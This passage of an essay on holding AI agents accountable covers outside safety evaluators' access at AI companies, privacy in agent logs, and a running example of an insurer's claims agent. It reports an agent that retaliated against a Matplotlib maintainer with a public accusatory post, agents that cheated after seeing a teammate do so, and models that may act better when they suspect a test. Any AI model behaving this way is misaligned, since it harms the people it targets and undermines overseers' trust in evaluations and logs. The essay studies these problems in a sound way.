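OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the programme because nobody was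 forcing OpenAI to do it.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the scope of their agreement. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had taken the whole assignment to cover "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. An outsider can't tell who is right without seeing the agreement. Apollo could complain in public only because it had kept the right to describe its working conditions. That right may prove to be one of the most useful terms in these contracts, because a reader who knows that evaluators saw one part of one model's training will draw narrower conclusions from a clean report.

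Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits the daily work, but METR operates under an agreement with the company it examines rather than with a bank examiner's legal authority. Anthropic seems to recognise this difference, because it aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

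None of these evaluators would have found the merged file, because they examine models and the companies that make them, not the insurer's database. An insurer that hired its own auditor would face the same choices about what the auditor could open, publish and complain about.

### Personal data and secrets in the log

The insurer has good reasons not to show everyone a full trace of the travel claim. The trace would contain a customer's travel and perhaps medical details, another customer's records, the fraud limit, and possibly the passwords the agent used to reach other systems. Storing it would create a second copy of the insurer's most sensitive data, which a thief could steal without breaking into the database.

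Chan also warns that whoever collects such records could use them for surveillance or sell them. He suggests collecting detailed records only where the stakes are high, such as in finance and law, or recording that an agent used a tool without recording the inputs or outputs. With the second approach, the insurer wouldn't have to store medical details, but its log would show only that the agent had contacted the scoring vendor, not the score of 0.81.

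*Redaction* can be more selective. Passwords have no value to an auditor, so software can strip them out before it writes the entry. Names are harder, because blacking out every name and date of birth would also hide the merge. The software could instead replace each person's name and date of birth with a consistent label, so that the auditor saw records for "person A" and "person B" in one file. That would reveal the error without identifying either person, although someone who knew the customers might still guess who they were from the details of a trip.

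The longer the insurer's *retention* of its traces, the more a thief can steal, but it may need them when a customer complains months after a refusal. A sensible compromise would be to delete the traces of paid claims fairly soon and keep those of refusals until the time for a complaint or lawsuit has passed.

With *tiered access*, different people see different versions of the same record. The customer could see their own data and the main reasons for the decision, claims staff could also see the score and the approval, and an auditor could see the whole trace with labels in place of names. The original could stay sealed unless two authorised people agreed to open it, and each opening would be logged. This answers much of the privacy objection, but the insurer still decides who belongs to which tier. A customer who suspects the insurer of hiding something has to rely on someone in a higher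 tier to check.

### An agent whose operator is unknown

All of this assumes that someone knows whose agent it is. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used free program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because the project wanted a human contributor for that task. The agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him by name of prejudice and of protecting his own position. Shambaugh described the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

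The code, the discussion and the blog post were all public, so Shambaugh had a fairly complete record of what the agent had done to him. But he didn't know who was running the agent, whether that person had asked for the attack, or whom to ask to take the post down. Someone later came forward anonymously as the operator and said they had not told the agent to write the post and had mostly left it to work alone. Outsiders could not confirm this from the public record.

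Identification could have answered some of these questions:

| What Shambaugh might have wanted to know | What could have shown it |
|---|---|
| Is this an agent or a person? | A basic agent identifier |
| Who can stop it? | An identifier linked to a verified operator |
| Which model and standing instructions does it use? | A detailed agent card, if accurate |
| Did the operator order the attack? | The operator's messages to the agent, from a log that the operator could not edit |

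An identifier would not have prevented the post, because the agent published it without needing anyone's permission. The identifier would have given Shambaugh someone to complain to, and an operator who expected complaints might have supervised the agent more closely. Answering the most serious question, about intent, requires the log as well as the name.

People can run such agents on their own computers, where no company sees the inputs and outputs. Chan explains that these users would have to attach identifiers and keep logs themselves, and that anyone planning misuse would not bother. He suggests asking more of the services that agents depend on. Companies that rent out computing power could look into unusually large uses, a bank could refuse any agent without a digital signature that identifies it, and a code-hosting site could require a verified operator for every agent's account.

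To detect undeclared agents, a site enforcing such a rule might end up checking everyone, including the many people who contribute to free software under false names, some for good reasons. The site could keep an operator's name private unless it received a serious complaint, which would protect most people's anonymity and still give victims a way to reach someone. Chan also warns that services might accept only agents from approved companies, leaving users with agents that don't suit their needs.

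### Past conduct and new conditions

Even if the insurer knew everything its claims agent had ever done, it might not know what the agent would do tomorrow. Suppose two agents both refuse claims with a score above 0.75, except that one ignores the score when a claim is above €5,000. If no customer has yet claimed more than €5,000, the two agents could have identical logs, and the insurer could not tell from past conduct which agent it had.

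A real agent's behaviour depends on far more than two numbers, and its surroundings keep changing. The agents in Vaid's experiments rarely cheated until they saw a teammate get away with it. An agent may also have a flaw from its training data that stays hidden until a particular phrase appears. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that testers who examine only the model can miss the effect of the surrounding software. An insurer that changes that software has, in effect, a partly new agent, and the existing record comes from the old one.

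The best answer to this problem is to test the agent in conditions that haven't yet occurred in practice. The insurer could give its agent invented claims above €5,000, files with conflicting birth dates, and forged instructions from a manager. But the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a new model often considered that it might be under test. If an agent behaves better when it detects a test, its test results are a weaker guide to how it will behave in real work. Reading its reasoning only partly solves this, because agents' accounts of their own conduct are often incomplete.

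Past conduct is still useful evidence when the task is narrow and little has changed. The insurer can deal with the remaining uncertainty by limiting what the agent can do. An agent without permission to refuse claims above €5,000 won't refuse one, so the insurer doesn't have to predict what it would do with that permission. But the limit also means giving up some of the work the insurer wanted the agent to do.

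### Seeing a system and being able to change it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made a more general argument in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), an article about holding algorithms to account. They trace an old ideal that seeing a system leads to knowing how it works, and that this knowledge makes it possible to govern the system. They describe ten ways this fails. The most important one here is that transparency can be disconnected from power. If the people who see a problem cannot act on it, and those responsible lose nothing by exposure, disclosure may do nothing except make people more cynical.

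They also object that transparency often leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and act on it. They doubt that looking inside an algorithm is enough, because the system that produces a result also includes people and institutions. The travel case supports this last point, since the merge, the lowered limit and the missing approval were all outside the model.

Suppose the insurer sent the customer everything: the trace, both original files, the history of the limit and an expert to explain them. The customer would know that the correct score was 0.62 and that the insurer should not have refused the claim. But they would still need the insurer to separate the records, restore the old limit and pay them the €1,840.

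Ananny and Crawford are right up to that point, but the customer does have some power. Under EU data protection law, the customer can require the insurer to correct wrong data about them. If the decision was fully automated, they can also contest it and ask for a person to review it. They can complain to a regulator or go to court. The customer could hardly use the right to correction without knowing about the merge, so visibility was very useful once they had a way to act on it.

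Within the insurer, too, different people may have the information and the authority to act on it. A claims handler may be able to read the whole trace but not override a refusal. The employee who lowered the limit had power over every borderline claim and may never have seen one of the customers it affected. Letting the handler pause a refusal, and requiring whoever sets the limit to review the claims it changes, would help customers more than a more detailed trace.

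A rule about missing records could help the customer without showing them anything. Suppose the law or the insurer's own contract made a refusal above €1,500 void unless the insurer could produce a record of approval. The auditor still couldn't tell whether anyone had approved this refusal, but that uncertainty would no longer hurt the customer, because the insurer would have to reopen the claim. The insurer would also have a strong reason to record the next approval.
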